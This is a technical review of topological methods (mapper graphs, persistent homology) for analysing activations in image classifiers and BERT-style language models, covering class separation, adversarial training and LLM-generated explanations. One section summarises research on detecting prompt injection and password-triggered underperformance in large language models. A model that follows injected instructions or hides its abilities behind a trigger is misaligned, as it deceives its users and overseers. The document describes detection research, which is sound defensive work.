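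None of the earlier layers shows such a clear fork between the two classes. Rathore and colleagues infer that the network first begins to tell them apart in the last layer, and suggest using forks for diagnosis. If the network still confuses two classes that have separated in some layer, an engineer could widen the later layers or add training images of those classes. The inference about the last layer is too strong, because a graph can lack a fork even when the activations of the two classes already differ. Horses and deer may differ in direction in an earlier layer but have similar norms, and a slightly too large ε would then merge them into one node. Purvine and colleagues later measured how mixed the nodes are in each layer instead of judging the graphs by eye.

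The same ResNet-18 layer also has a fork between frogs and cats, which Rathore and colleagues connect with the animals' similar postures. It comes from a graph with different settings, as a list of all these examples shows:

| Structure | Network and layer | Intervals | Overlap | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-face fork | InceptionV1, 4c | 70 | 30% | Adapted (1,330) |
| Wheel-tread fork | InceptionV1, 4c | 70 | 30% | Adapted (1,330) |
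| Loop of mammal parts | InceptionV1, 4d | 70 | 30% | Fixed (1,000) |
| Bird-mammal fork | InceptionV1, 5a | 70 | 30% | Fixed (1,000) |
| Loop of bird parts | InceptionV1, 5a | 70 | 30% | Adapted (790) |
| Horse-deer fork | ResNet-18, last | 40 | 20% | Not stated |
| Frog-cat fork | ResNet-18, last | 100 | 40% | Not stated |

Rathore and colleagues picked these examples by hand. For InceptionV1 they limited their options by using the same six combinations of settings in every layer, but that still left 54 graphs to choose from. They do not report whether the leg-face fork appears in the other five graphs of layer 4c, or how many forks and loops had no clear meaning. Without that count, readers cannot tell how often a fork matches a distinction that people would recognise.

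In layer 5b, two nodes with many neighbours both connect to groups that Rathore and colleagues describe as square, round, pointed and bottle-shaped objects. The square objects are envelopes and bath towels around one node, and vests and breastplates around the other. Rathore and colleagues suggest that the activations may repeat the same arrangement in different places, but call the observation speculative. With 1,000 classes and categories as broad as "round" and "pointed", an observer could probably find similar groups around many nodes.

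TopoAct acknowledges the danger of confirmation bias and argues that only automatic tuning of the settings can remove it. Tuning would not be enough, since a person would still choose which forks to present and what to call them. Testing the names on new photographs would address both problems and doesn't have to wait for better tuning. Readers can look for the forks themselves, because the public repository, *Code for our paper titled TopoAct*, includes the viewer with the ImageNet and CIFAR data already loaded. But the repository holds only this front-end code, so rebuilding the graphs from new photographs requires other software.

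## How class separation changes from layer to layer

A fork between horses and deer in the last layer of ResNet-18 does not show where in the network the two classes began to separate. To study this, Purvine and colleagues built mapper graphs for several layers of a ResNet-18 and measured how mixed the classes in their nodes were. They used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the L2 norm as the lens, and 40 intervals with 25% overlap. Because the network had been trained on the labels of these same images, one would expect its last layers to separate them well, and new images would have been a harder test.

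### Which patches go into the cloud

A convolutional layer produces one activation vector per patch, and someone has to decide which patches to include. Purvine and colleagues compared several samplings:

- Random sampling takes one random patch from each image, as Rathore and colleagues did in *TopoAct*.
- Full sampling takes every patch. With a 4 × 4 grid, this would give 16 vectors per image and 800,000 in total.
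- Foreground sampling takes the patch that covers the most pixels of the object.
- Background sampling takes the patch that covers the most pixels outside the object.

The last two require a mask, which marks each pixel as object or background. The masks came from two existing methods, GrabCut and DeepLabV3. GrabCut starts from a rough outline of the object, models the colours inside and outside it, and searches for the boundary that best separates the two. DeepLabV3 is a neural network that labels each pixel with a type of object. Both make mistakes, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so a small error in the mask can change which patch is chosen.

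Ballester and colleagues note in their survey that random and full sampling gave similar branching patterns. This is some reassurance, since *TopoAct* left open how much the graphs depend on the sampling. With full sampling, however, neighbouring patches of one photograph contain much of the same content and always share its label. DBSCAN needs only five neighbours to start a cluster, so a few photographs of deer could produce a node that looks like a general "deer" group.

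### A mixed centre with single-class branches

At layer 16, the deepest layer they examined, Purvine and colleagues found a centre of low-norm nodes that contained many classes. Branches led from this centre to higher-norm nodes, which mostly contained a single class. The separation was weaker in earlier layers.

Some classes share a branch from the centre. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, *Mapper Interactive* found one branch shared by automobiles and trucks, in addition to the one shared by deer and horses. The paper concludes that the network represents the two classes in each pair as more similar to each other than to the other classes. A PCA plot of the same vectors separated the classes less well and did not show these relationships clearly.

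The geometry of the lens would create a mixed centre whether or not the network is unsure about the images there. Two vectors of length r with an angle θ between them are 2r sin(θ/2) apart, which equals r at 60°. The Mapper Interactive example used a DBSCAN radius of 8.71, so two vectors of length 8 at this angle would count as neighbours, while two vectors of length 10 would not. Any two vectors shorter than half the radius are neighbours whatever their directions. The network's uncertainty may also explain part of the mixing, since a patch of plain sky could produce a weak response whatever the photograph shows.

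The graph could therefore have a mixed centre and pure branches even if the classes pointed in equally distinct directions at every norm. Clustering by angle instead of Euclidean distance would be one way to check. If the centre stayed mixed, the short vectors would really be less specific to a class.

With foreground sampling, Purvine and colleagues also saw separation at layer 15. They suggest that choosing patches by their content reveals class structure earlier in the network than random sampling does, but Ballester and colleagues write that the earlier separation "is not evident from the experiments". One difficulty is that the radius ε varied with both the layer and the sampling, so two graphs of layer 15 may differ because foreground patches are more distinctive or because the clustering used a different radius. Drawing both graphs over the same range of radii would help distinguish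 these explanations.

Purvine and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten ImageNet classes and four network architectures, and again found branches for individual classes. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to ResNet-18 or to tiny images. But they examined only the last layers, so the results don't show how separation changes with depth. Using only ten of the 1,000 classes also makes them easier to separate, because it removes most of the similar classes that might have filled the gaps between branches.

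### Why background patches separate too

Background patches also formed class branches. One explanation is that backgrounds can indicate the class, since ships are usually on water and deer are often among trees. *Noise or Signal* (2020) trained models on images from a nine-class version of ImageNet that contained only backgrounds, and these models still classified ordinary photographs correctly about 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

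The other explanation is that a background patch in a deep layer also contains information about the object. Each convolution combines neighbouring patches, so the area of the image that can influence one vector, its receptive field, grows with depth. In the last layers of ResNet-18 it is, in theory, wider than a CIFAR-10 image. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that pixels near the centre of the receptive field have much more influence than those near its edge, and that the effective area is only a fraction of the theoretical one. A distant object therefore has less influence on the vector, but still has some. In an image that the object nearly fills, even the patch with the most background will probably include part of the object.

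Training also encourages this. A ResNet averages the vectors of all patches in its last convolutional layer before it classifies the image, so evidence for "deer" contributes equally to a correct classification whether it comes from a patch of background trees or from a patch of the deer itself.

To tell the two explanations apart, one could erase the object before the image enters the network, then build the graph from the same background patches. If the branches still appeared, context would be enough to produce them. The reverse experiment would keep the object and replace its surroundings. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) makes such images by pasting objects onto plain black, plain white or random-noise backgrounds. Without such a test, the background branches are not good evidence that the network relies on context.

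### Measuring how mixed the nodes are

Purvine and colleagues did not rely only on looking at the graphs. They defined three measures of purity, each built on the one before:

- The node-wise purity of node i is αᵢ = 1/cᵢ, where cᵢ is the number of different classes in the node.
- The point-wise purity βₓ of a point x is the average of αᵢ over all the nodes that contain x.
- The class-wise purity γ_y of a class y is the average of βₓ over all the points of that class in the graph.

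Suppose node A contains only deer, and node B contains deer and horses. The node-wise purity is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Of the three deer, one is only in A, one is only in B, and one is in both. Their point-wise purities are 1, 0.5 and 0.75, so the class-wise purity of deer is 0.75. The horses are all in B, so their class-wise purity is 0.5.

Purity was generally higher in deeper layers, which agrees with the drawings, but class-wise purity stayed below 0.6. A class would score 0.6 if a fifth of its points were in pure nodes and the rest were in nodes with two classes. The formula exaggerates mixing, so even a network that classifies well can have low scores. A node with 99 deer and one horse scores 0.5, the same as a node with 50 of each, because both contain two classes.

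This also makes purity depend on node size. Suppose 1% of the points in a deer region come from other classes and are scattered at random. A node of 10 points has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a node of 200 points has only a 13% chance. A layer with smaller nodes will therefore have higher purity than a layer with larger ones, even when the classes are equally mixed in both. Since ε changed from layer to layer, part of the rise in purity could come from that change.

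Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing and Analyzing the Topology of Neuron Activations in Deep Adversarial Training*, used a measure that takes the proportions into account. It is based on entropy, which is zero when every point in a node has the same label and highest when all labels are equally common. If pₖ is the share of the node's points that belong to class k, the entropy is H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. With K classes in the dataset, the purity of the node is

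1 − H / log K

The two measures give quite different scores for a dataset of ten classes:

| Node | 1 / number of classes | Entropy-based purity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deer | 1 | 1 |
| 99 deer, 1 horse | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 50 deer, 50 horses | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 10 points from each of ten classes | 0.1 | 0 |

The stray horse lowers the entropy-based measure only slightly. The measure's values are harder to compare between datasets because they depend on K. An even mix of two classes scores 0.70 when there are ten classes but 0.90 when there are 1,000.

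Neither formula accounts for points that DBSCAN discards as noise. A class-wise average includes only the points that appear in the graph, so if the ambiguous deer are also the isolated ones, discarding them makes the class look purer. Reporting the share of each class that is missing would reveal this. It would also help to shuffle the labels many times while keeping the graph fixed, recomputing the purity each time. A layer's real score could then be compared with the purity that node sizes alone produce.

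Purvine and colleagues published no purity plots for background sampling, so the evidence that backgrounds separate the classes comes from the drawings alone.

### Class overlap measured without a graph

The more recent *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (Majhi, 2026) also uses shuffled labels in this way, but without mapper. Majhi observes that researchers usually judge whether one layer separates classes better than another by looking at a curve, without testing whether the difference exceeds chance. His method reduces the activation vectors to five dimensions with PCA and places a ball of radius r around every point. For two classes, it takes the region where the balls of one overlap those of the other and computes its Euler characteristic, which in two dimensions is the number of pieces minus the number of holes. The method sums the absolute value of this number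 over a range of r and divides the total by the average for randomly shuffled labels. The result is about 1 when the classes are no more separate than random groups, and near 0 when they hardly overlap.

In ResNet-56, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, the average quotient over all pairs of classes fell from 0.72 after the first convolution to 0.63, 0.57 and 0.18 after the three main stages. Most of the separation therefore happened late, as in the mapper graphs, but it began before the last stage. Through the first stage, cats and dogs were not measurably more separated than randomly labelled groups. Their separation became statistically significant in the second stage, and their quotient was still 0.53 in the third. This is another reason to doubt that two classes first separate in the layer where a mapper graph first forks.

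Separation doesn't always increase with depth. Majhi also trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from scratch, and its average quotient fell to 0.31 in the sixth block, then rose to 0.39 just before the classifier. A pretrained vision transformer showed no such reversal, apart from tiny fluctuations in the deepest blocks. Simpler measures gave conflicting results about the reversal. The share of a point's nearest neighbours from the other class kept falling in the network trained from scratch, so whether its classes became more mixed depends on how one defines mixing.

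The study also shows that a change in vector length can easily be mistaken for a change in class separation. An early version of the test compared overlap between stages of training without correcting for scale. In the first epoch, or pass through the training data, every significant result was in the wrong direction because the activations had spread out. Dividing by a length scale fixed the problem. In mapper, choosing ε separately for each layer also corrects for scale, but only roughly, because the same radius applies to both the short and the long vectors in a layer.

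### One hundred training runs

A finding about one network may not hold for another with the same architecture trained from different random weights. Purvine and colleagues tested this for persistent homology with the 100 copies of ResNet-18 whose layer distances had an average correlation of about 0.91. They passed 1,000 test images through the network and, at each layer, kept each image's vector with the largest norm. They plotted each feature in the barcode as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other, and compared the layers' plots using the sliced Wasserstein distance. This distance projects two plots onto many lines and averages how far the points of one must move along each line to match the other.

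The correlation could be high partly because the distance is insensitive. Ballester and colleagues report that it failed some standard sensitivity tests, which check whether a measure of difference between layers responds to changes it should detect.

The mapper graphs, by contrast, came from a single trained model. Stable distances between barcodes do not imply stable graphs, because a barcode records neither branches nor labels. Deer might share a branch with horses in one copy of the model and with dogs in another, while the barcodes remained almost the same. The barcodes and graphs were also computed from different sets of points. Keeping only the vector with the largest norm in each image removes many of the weak responses that could make up the mixed centre of the graph. Testing whether the graphs are equally stable would require building them for all 100 copies with the same rule for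 choosing ε, then measuring how often the same pairs of classes share a branch and how much each class's purity varies.

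## What noise and adversarial perturbations do to the graph

When the input images change, their points in the embedding cloud move, and a new mapper graph may show which classes have become mixed. An adversarial perturbation moves the points in a direction chosen to cause errors. Random noise isn't chosen this way, so it is a useful baseline. If noise of the same size has the same effect on a graph, the effect isn't specific to the attack.

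### Random noise

Purvine and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and rebuilt the graphs for layer 16 of ResNet-18. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the graphs kept their class branches. As the noise grew, the classes became harder to tell apart.

The choice of patches also mattered. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the branches were still good in a graph built from the five patches of each image that covered the most foreground. They were less clear in graphs built from one foreground patch per image or from all 16 patches. The number of points doesn't fully explain this, because the graph with all 16 patches had the most points. But the five-patch graph also had the largest clustering radius, 11.0, compared with 10.65 for one foreground patch and 8.52 for all patches.

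For each sampling, Purvine and colleagues kept the radius ε at its value for the clean images, which avoids a problem in their comparison of layers, where ε changed from graph to graph. But a fixed radius allows a fair comparison only if the activations keep their scale. The branches could fade if noise makes the vectors shorter, because the old radius may then merge separate classes, as it may already do in the mixed centre of the clean graphs. They could also fade if noise spreads the vectors out, because DBSCAN then discards more of them.

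The slices can also change. All the graphs had 40 intervals of equal length, so a few vectors with unusually large norms would widen every interval. One could check for these effects by drawing each noisy graph twice over the same intervals, once with the clean radius and once with the noisy cloud's elbow value.

Purvine and colleagues judged the noisy graphs by eye and gave no purity scores for them. They say the result matches the intuition that noise lowers accuracy. If they had measured accuracy at each noise level, they would have learned whether the graph deteriorates before accuracy does, in which case the graph would be useful as a warning.

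### Training against the worst perturbation

Zhou and colleagues approached adversarial perturbations through adversarial training, a standard defence in which a network learns from attacked images. Its objective is

min over θ, max over ξ₁, …, ξₙ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(h_θ(ξᵢ), yᵢ), where ‖ξᵢ − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ δ for every i

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its correct label, and ξᵢ is an altered version of the image. The network h has weights θ, and the loss ℓ is large when the network's answer is wrong. The inner part of the formula gives the greatest loss that altered images can cause while staying within a small distance δ of the originals. The outer part minimizes this worst loss over the weights.

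In practice, training alternates between attacking the images and adjusting the weights. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Like feature visualization, it changes the pixels step by step, but it does so to raise the loss. If a step moves the image too far from the original, PGD moves it back within the limit. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

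The number p determines how a perturbation's size is measured. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change in any single pixel. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 under ℓ∞ and 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 under ℓ2. For the same limit δ, an ℓ∞ attack can therefore make every change that an ℓ2 attack can, and many more. Zhou and colleagues treat ℓ∞ as the stronger attack, which is true when the limits are equal but may not be if the ℓ2 limit is much larger.

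They trained two kinds of network, each with and without attacks:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Multilayer perceptron, the simple design without convolutions | ResNet-18 |
| Layer | Last | Last convolutional |
| Vectors | One per image | One random patch per image, from a 4 × 4 grid |
| Point cloud | 60,000 points in 10 dimensions | 50,000 points in 512 dimensions |

The lens was the L2 norm. Their tool, MIAT, extends Mapper Interactive to show the images in selected nodes for both the normally trained and the adversarially trained network.

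### Mixed nodes and inaccurate nodes

Without adversarial training, the MNIST network classified 97.48% of the images correctly, and most nodes had very high accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the mixed nodes lie around the network's decision boundaries, where its answer changes. Some of these nodes combined 2s with 7s, or 3s with 5s or 9s. Accuracy in these examples was still between 97% and 100%. A mixed node isn't necessarily inaccurate, because the network can evidently separate digits whose vectors DBSCAN puts in one cluster.

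As the attacks became stronger, more nodes in the MNIST graphs had low accuracy. Ballester and colleagues report in their survey that in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the nodes' average purity, weighted by size, fell together with test accuracy. Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks lower accuracy by making images harder to distinguish in activation space.

The causal part of this conclusion is weak, especially for MNIST. The last layer of that network has ten neurons, as many as there are digits, and a classifier of this type normally chooses the digit with the highest output. If the outputs for 3s and 5s become mixed up, the network will make more mistakes almost by definition, so the graph and the accuracy measure nearly the same thing.

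The CIFAR-10 result is more informative because the vectors come from before the classifier, and because purity is measured on training images and accuracy on test images. Purity fell even though the ResNet-18 was overfitted to its training images and would be expected to separate them better than new ones.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of a perturbation on a network, because adversarial training changes the weights as well as the inputs. A network trained against a strong attack may arrange even clean images differently. Measuring the effect of the attack alone would require passing clean images, attacked images and images with random noise of the same size through the same network.

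### Choosing vulnerable images

Users can also choose images for further training with MIAT. They find nodes with low accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues call weak regions, and select the misclassified images in them. Ballester and colleagues report that training on these images improved the MNIST network only marginally and had no effect on ResNet-18.

Even a larger improvement would not have shown that the graph was useful. Anyone with the labels can list the misclassified images without building a graph, and Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such images affect robustness more than correctly classified ones do. The right test would compare images from weak regions with the same number of misclassified images chosen at random. If the images from weak regions helped more, their position in the graph would contain information that the list of errors lacks.

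The graph does help a person look for patterns in the errors. A list shows the misclassified images one at a time, while a node groups those with similar activations alongside images that the network classified correctly. This might reveal, for example, that many of the errors involve 7s with a crossbar.

### Does an attack imitate the target class?

A small perturbation that makes a network misclassify a 3 as an 8 might work by activating the neurons that normally respond to an 8. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) tested this idea with persistent homology in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*.

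Their graphs are very different from mapper graphs. Each image has its own graph, whose nodes are all the neurons in the network, including the input pixels. An edge joins two neurons in consecutive layers, and its weight is |w × h|, where h is the first neuron's activation and w is the network's weight between the two. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.5 give an edge of weight 1. The method adds edges from the heaviest to the lightest and records how separate pieces appear and merge. The resulting subgraphs show which connections respond most strongly to the image.

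Gebhart and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise an image's class from these subgraphs, using only unaltered images. They then tested it on 2,000 adversarial images for each network, all of which the network had misclassified. The classifier recovered the true class for 70% to 83% of them, depending on the network and on whether the images came from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

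They also found that 80% to 100% of adversarial images, depending on the network, produced more edges than the originals. If the attack imitated the target class, these extra edges should also occur in the subgraphs of ordinary images of that class, but Gebhart and colleagues found no such match. They conclude that the perturbation works through the structure the original image activates and changes that structure's effects in later layers. Random noise of equal size affected the subgraphs differently, so the direction of the perturbation mattered as well as its size.

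In the recovery result, the classifier could have recognised the 3 partly from the picture rather than from anything the network had worked out. A person can still see a 3 in the attacked image, and the subgraphs include edges from the pixels. Repeating the test with only edges from the later layers would show how far the original class survives in those layers. The finding about the added edges doesn't have this weakness, although it comes from small networks and a variant of AlexNet, an early image classifier.

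In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert (2022) hypothesises that such edges appear because adversarial inputs travel along under-optimised connections, which training has adjusted less well than the main ones. This would explain why the extra edges do not belong to the target class.

These accounts and the mapper results are compatible, but neither confirms the other. An attacked image of a 3 could keep much of its original structure through most of the network and still end up among other digits in the last layer, the only one Zhou and colleagues examined. A single mapper graph of clean and attacked images from one fixed network would connect the two lines of work. If attacked 3s that the network classifies as 8s landed in the same nodes as ordinary 8s, the attack would have imitated the target class at that layer. If they instead formed their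 own nodes, or stayed with the 3s until late in the network, the graph would support Gebhart and colleagues. Rathore and colleagues suggested studying attacks layer by layer as a possible use of *TopoAct*.

### Prompt injection and hidden triggers in language models

For newer and larger models, the closest evidence again comes from persistent homology. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) studied six language models with between 3.8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One experiment used prompt injection, in which a retrieved document contained a hidden instruction that competed with the user's request. In another, they fine-tuned two models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Each point in their point clouds was the activation vector of an input's last token.

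The attacks had a similar effect across models and layers. Adversarial inputs produced more dispersed point clouds than normal inputs did. These clouds had fewer loops, and the loops appeared at larger distances and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression" because a few large features replace many small ones.

In a mapper graph, such a change in scale would raise the same problem of choosing ε as the noisy images did.

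A classifier that used summaries of the barcodes perfectly separated samples of normal inputs from samples of adversarial ones. Each barcode described a sample of 4,096 inputs, so the result applies to large groups, not individual prompts. The samples also can't have been independent, because Fay and colleagues drew 64 normal and 64 adversarial samples, more than 500,000 draws in total, from a dataset of about 62,000 inputs. The same inputs must have appeared in many samples, including some used for training and some used for testing.

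Simple linear classifiers did almost as well on individual vectors. For Mistral 7B, they were 87% to 99.5% accurate in the first layer and at least 99.5% accurate in the other layers tested. Fay and colleagues acknowledge this and reasonably argue that the barcodes add a geometric description of the difference, but that description may apply to more than attacks. A prompt injection adds a second task to the text, and a harmless second task might also change the shape of the cloud. Documents with harmless extra instructions would be the equivalent of random noise in the image experiments.

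### What a detector would need

A detector has to decide whether a single new input is adversarial. Gebhart and Schrater (2017) built one using persistent homology that was 98% accurate on MNIST. If it caught 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of normal images, and one image in 1,000 was adversarial, only about 5% of the images it flagged would be adversarial. A detector for everyday use would need a much lower false alarm rate.

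The mapper studies don't provide a detector. Their graphs summarise tens of thousands of inputs, and finding the inaccurate nodes requires correct labels, which nobody has for a new image. One could assign a new vector to the nearest node in its slice and flag the vector if that node is mixed or if it is too far from any cluster. This rule would need testing on attacks that weren't used to build the graph. Working with one layer at a time may also limit detection. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) argue in *NeuroTrace* that most detectors rely on signals within single layers and neglect the flow of information between layers, which they record in their own graphs.

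The idea that vulnerable images lie in mixed nodes can be tested, because it predicts that these images should need smaller perturbations to change the network's answer than images in pure nodes. An obvious alternative predictor is the gap between the network's two highest outputs for an image, which should also be small near a decision boundary and can be computed without a graph. If nodes predicted vulnerability better than this gap, the graph would provide information about the attack beyond the loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' results show only that mixing and errors increase together.

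## Word meanings in language model embeddings, and their automated explanation

Besides image classifiers, Rathore and colleagues studied pretrained BERT-base without fine-tuning. Their 12 point clouds contain roughly 82,000 tokens from the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus, a collection of English texts. About 11,000 of these tokens are punctuation marks. Vivek Srikumar, a specialist in language processing at the University of Utah, helped interpret the graphs. Words are easier to check than image patches because anyone can open a node and read the sentences in it.

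### One word on several branches

In layer 12, the last layer, a chain of nodes containing both "me" and "my" splits into a branch for "me" and a branch for the possessive "my". One "me" lies in a node on the "my" branch. It comes from the sentence "I was riding on me bike", where "me" is a dialect form of "my". Spelling alone could explain the rest of the split but not this placement, for which BERT evidently used the surrounding words. One sentence is weak evidence, but one could easily write a hundred sentences with the dialect form and count how many of these "me" tokens are grouped with "my".

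In layer 9, tokens of the same word are in different places depending on how the writer used it. Some nodes around "water" contain tokens from sentences about the sea. Another contains tokens from recipes ("2 cups water") and connects to other cooking liquids, such as olive oil. The separation is incomplete, since at least one node mixes tokens from sentences about rain, rinsing under the tap and the sea.

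Another fork in layer 9 divides prepositions that express time from prepositions that express place. The word "in" occurs on both branches, since it can express either time ("in March") or place ("in Paris"). This fork is the clearest of the examples because spelling can't explain it. Srikumar belongs to a project that classifies prepositions by such meanings, so he was well placed to recognise the distinction, but also more likely to look for it. A fork between uses of "after" and "when" was harder to interpret. Both words express time, but "when" can also introduce an explanation or a cause.

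### Word form early, context later

In the example from layer 3, by contrast, a node of general adjectives divides into one branch about size, with words such as "bigger" and "largest", and another about quality, with words such as "better" and "best". Each branch collects words with similar dictionary meanings, regardless of the sentences they come from. Rathore and colleagues interpret this contrast as confirming earlier findings that BERT's lower layers represent local grammar and the meanings of words out of context, while its later layers represent the structure and meaning of whole sentences.

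This is to be expected, because every occurrence of "in" enters the first layer with the same word vector, adjusted only for its position in the text, and each layer then adds context.

The graphs themselves are weaker evidence for the contrast. The layer 3 graph uses cosine distance (1 − cos θ for two vectors at an angle θ), which ignores the vectors' lengths, while the layer 9 graphs use Euclidean distance. The examples also use different words. Rathore and colleagues do not show where "in" lies in layer 3, or whether the adjectives still group by dictionary meaning in layer 9. A fair comparison would follow one word through the layers with the same settings.

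### Ten thousand nodes to read

For every example above, somebody had to open the nodes, read the sentences and think of a description. This doesn't scale. The graphs that Yan and colleagues built from BERT-base and a collection of texts about countries have an average of 823 nodes per layer, or almost 10,000 across the 12 layers.

Their program, Explainable Mapper, gives the first reading to a language model, GPT-4o. It can explain five kinds of element:

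- A node is explained by what its words and sentences have in common.
- An edge is explained by comparing the words that its two nodes share with those that belong to only one of them.
- A path is the shortest chain of nodes between two nodes that the user picks, and the explanation describes how usage changes along it.
- A component is explained in the same way as a node, but as a whole.
- A trajectory is a series of sentences that turns a sentence from one node into a sentence from another by small edits.

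Yan and colleagues left out loops, which are prominent in *TopoAct*, because earlier statistical work had shown that small loops in mapper graphs can be artefacts.

### The Explanation Agent

The program has an Explanation Agent and a Verification Agent. Both consist of fixed prompts and calculations and do no planning, so they are less independent than the word "agent" suggests.

To explain a node, the program sends GPT-4o the node's sentences, with the relevant word in each marked by square brackets. It prompts GPT-4o to act as a linguist and consider part of speech, surrounding words, tone, subject, context and meaning. GPT-4o returns three keywords and a summary of at most 50 words. With other prompts, GPT-4o compares two nodes or components, or describes the changes along an edge or a path.

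GPT-4o receives only the sentences, not activation vectors, distances or lens values. The graph affects the explanation only by determining which sentences go into the prompt.

To build a trajectory between two uses of a word, GPT-4o writes intermediate sentences, changing one word at a time where possible, and the program runs each through BERT, the model being studied. For each resulting vector, the program finds the nearest original data point that lies within ε and in the same lens interval, and assigns the vector to that point's node or edge. In one example, 13 intermediate sentences connected two uses of "about". The vector for "about" moved from a component for approximate amounts to one for topics when "20 minutes" became "the car repair", and then to one for the causes of feelings when "some thoughts" became "doubts".

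### The Verification Agent

The Verification Agent tests the explanations of nodes, edges, paths and components. For a node, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes five variants of each sentence, either rephrasing it or replacing one word. It keeps the word in brackets and adds no negation.
2. The studied model, such as BERT, turns the variants into vectors, and the program discards those that have moved too far from the node.
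3. GPT-4o explains the remaining variants, using the same prompt as before.
4. MiniLM, a small model that represents sentences as vectors, converts the two explanations into vectors a and b. Their cosine similarity, a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), is the consistency score.

The filter in the second step keeps a variant if its average distance from the node's original vectors is smaller than the average distance between pairs of those vectors. This can exclude even an exact copy of an original vector. Suppose a node contains four vectors, at 0, 1, 2 and 9 on a line. The average distance between pairs is 4.7, but a copy of the vector at 9 has an average distance of 6 from the four originals, so the filter would reject it. The second explanation is therefore based mainly on the node's most typical sentences, which makes it more likely to resemble the first.

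Trajectories have no automatic check, so users have to inspect the sentences themselves.

### From selection to verdict

In Yan and colleagues' study with six experts, one expert (E2) searched for "resource" in layer 10 of BERT-base and found two components. After reading the sentences, he hypothesized that the first component was about island countries and the second about mainland countries.

E2 then asked for a comparison of the two components. GPT-4o said that the first concerned the "abundance or lack" of resources and the second their "scarcity". The consistency score was 0.92. E2 rejected the explanation because lack and scarcity are nearly the same thing, and he remarked that the high score could be misleading.

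He reread the sentences to see why islands were missing from the explanation and found island countries in the second component too, so his own hypothesis was incomplete. The tool helped him here, but only because he disagreed with its explanation and went back to the sentences.

### Five models and two collections of text

Yan and colleagues applied the method to five models, all of which read a whole text at once, as BERT does:

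| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | Both collections |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | STREUSLE |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 768 | STREUSLE |
| DeBERTa | 12 | 768 | STREUSLE |
| ModernBERT | 22 | 768 | World Factbook |

In the STREUSLE collection, linguists labelled prepositions and possessives by their role, such as time or topic. The four models used with it were fine-tuned to predict these labels, following *TopoBERT*, an earlier mapper study of fine-tuned models. The other collection contains 27,504 words from 2,252 sentences of the CIA's World Factbook, a reference work about countries. BERT-base and ModernBERT were used with this collection without fine-tuning.

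The best replication of earlier findings tracks the word "since" across the layers of the fine-tuned BERT-base, a comparison that *TopoAct* lacked. In layer 1, tokens that mean "from that time on" and tokens that mean "because" share nodes. By layer 6, they lie along a path, with the two meanings towards opposite ends. In layer 12, they are in three separate components, along with other words that have the same labels.

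The result for layer 12 is the least surprising, because the model had been trained to predict these labels. The points also come from the training examples, so the clean separation may partly reflect memorisation. The path in layer 6 is more interesting, although fine-tuning also changed that layer.

In one example from layer 4, a mapper graph showed both the shared role of six words and their differences more clearly than flat projections did. PCA mixed "my", "your" and "our" in one region and "her", "his" and "their" in another. UMAP split the six words into five largely separate clusters. The mapper graph placed them in one connected component that divided into nodes for the individual words.

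The fine-tuned models differed in how they represented "from". BERT-tiny, with only 4.4 million parameters, mixed tokens that mark a source with tokens that mark an originator, such as the sender of a gift. RoBERTa put them in separate components. DeBERTa and BERT-base grouped the originator tokens with possessives such as "my" and "their".

### ModernBERT and the World Factbook

Few researchers had studied ModernBERT's embeddings before this comparison with BERT-base. In the last layer, BERT-base's graph had several medium-sized components, including one for "economic", "economy" and "GDP". ModernBERT's graph had a few medium-sized components and one large one, which grouped "economy" and "GDP" with broader terms such as "tourism" and "agriculture". Both graphs separated the fiscal uses of "government" from the political ones. ModernBERT also had a component for the world's five oceans.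 In the middle layers, BERT-base had more small, orderly groups than ModernBERT, such as the names of months in layer 6.

In both models, related forms such as "grow", "grew" and "growth" started in separate places and gradually merged. As context accumulates, different words with related uses come together, while different uses of one word, such as "since", move apart.

Yan and colleagues suggest that ModernBERT may connect ideas across subjects, while BERT-base preserves finer distinctions. The clustering could also explain the difference. Because ε is the median distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, only half of the words in each cloud have five neighbours within ε, and slicing the cloud lowers that share further. The graphs therefore mainly show the denser half of each cloud. If ModernBERT's dense regions are closer together relative to ε, they will merge into a large component regardless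 of what the words mean.

The World Factbook graphs are also very fragmented. For BERT-base, the graph of a layer has on average 823 nodes in 487 components, or about 1.7 nodes per component. Many components must be single nodes, with no edges or paths to explain, and mapper does little more than ordinary clustering for the words in them. The fine-tuned BERT-base graphs are better connected, with an average of 360 nodes in 56 components.

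### Six experts and 26 explanations

The first version of *Explainable Mapper*, from 2025, relied on replication studies for evaluation. The 2026 revision added a study with six experts: a master's student, three doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers. All of them knew language model embeddings well, but none had used mapper. Each 90-minute session used BERT-base and the World Factbook, and included a tutorial, 10 minutes of free exploration and 20 minutes of tasks.

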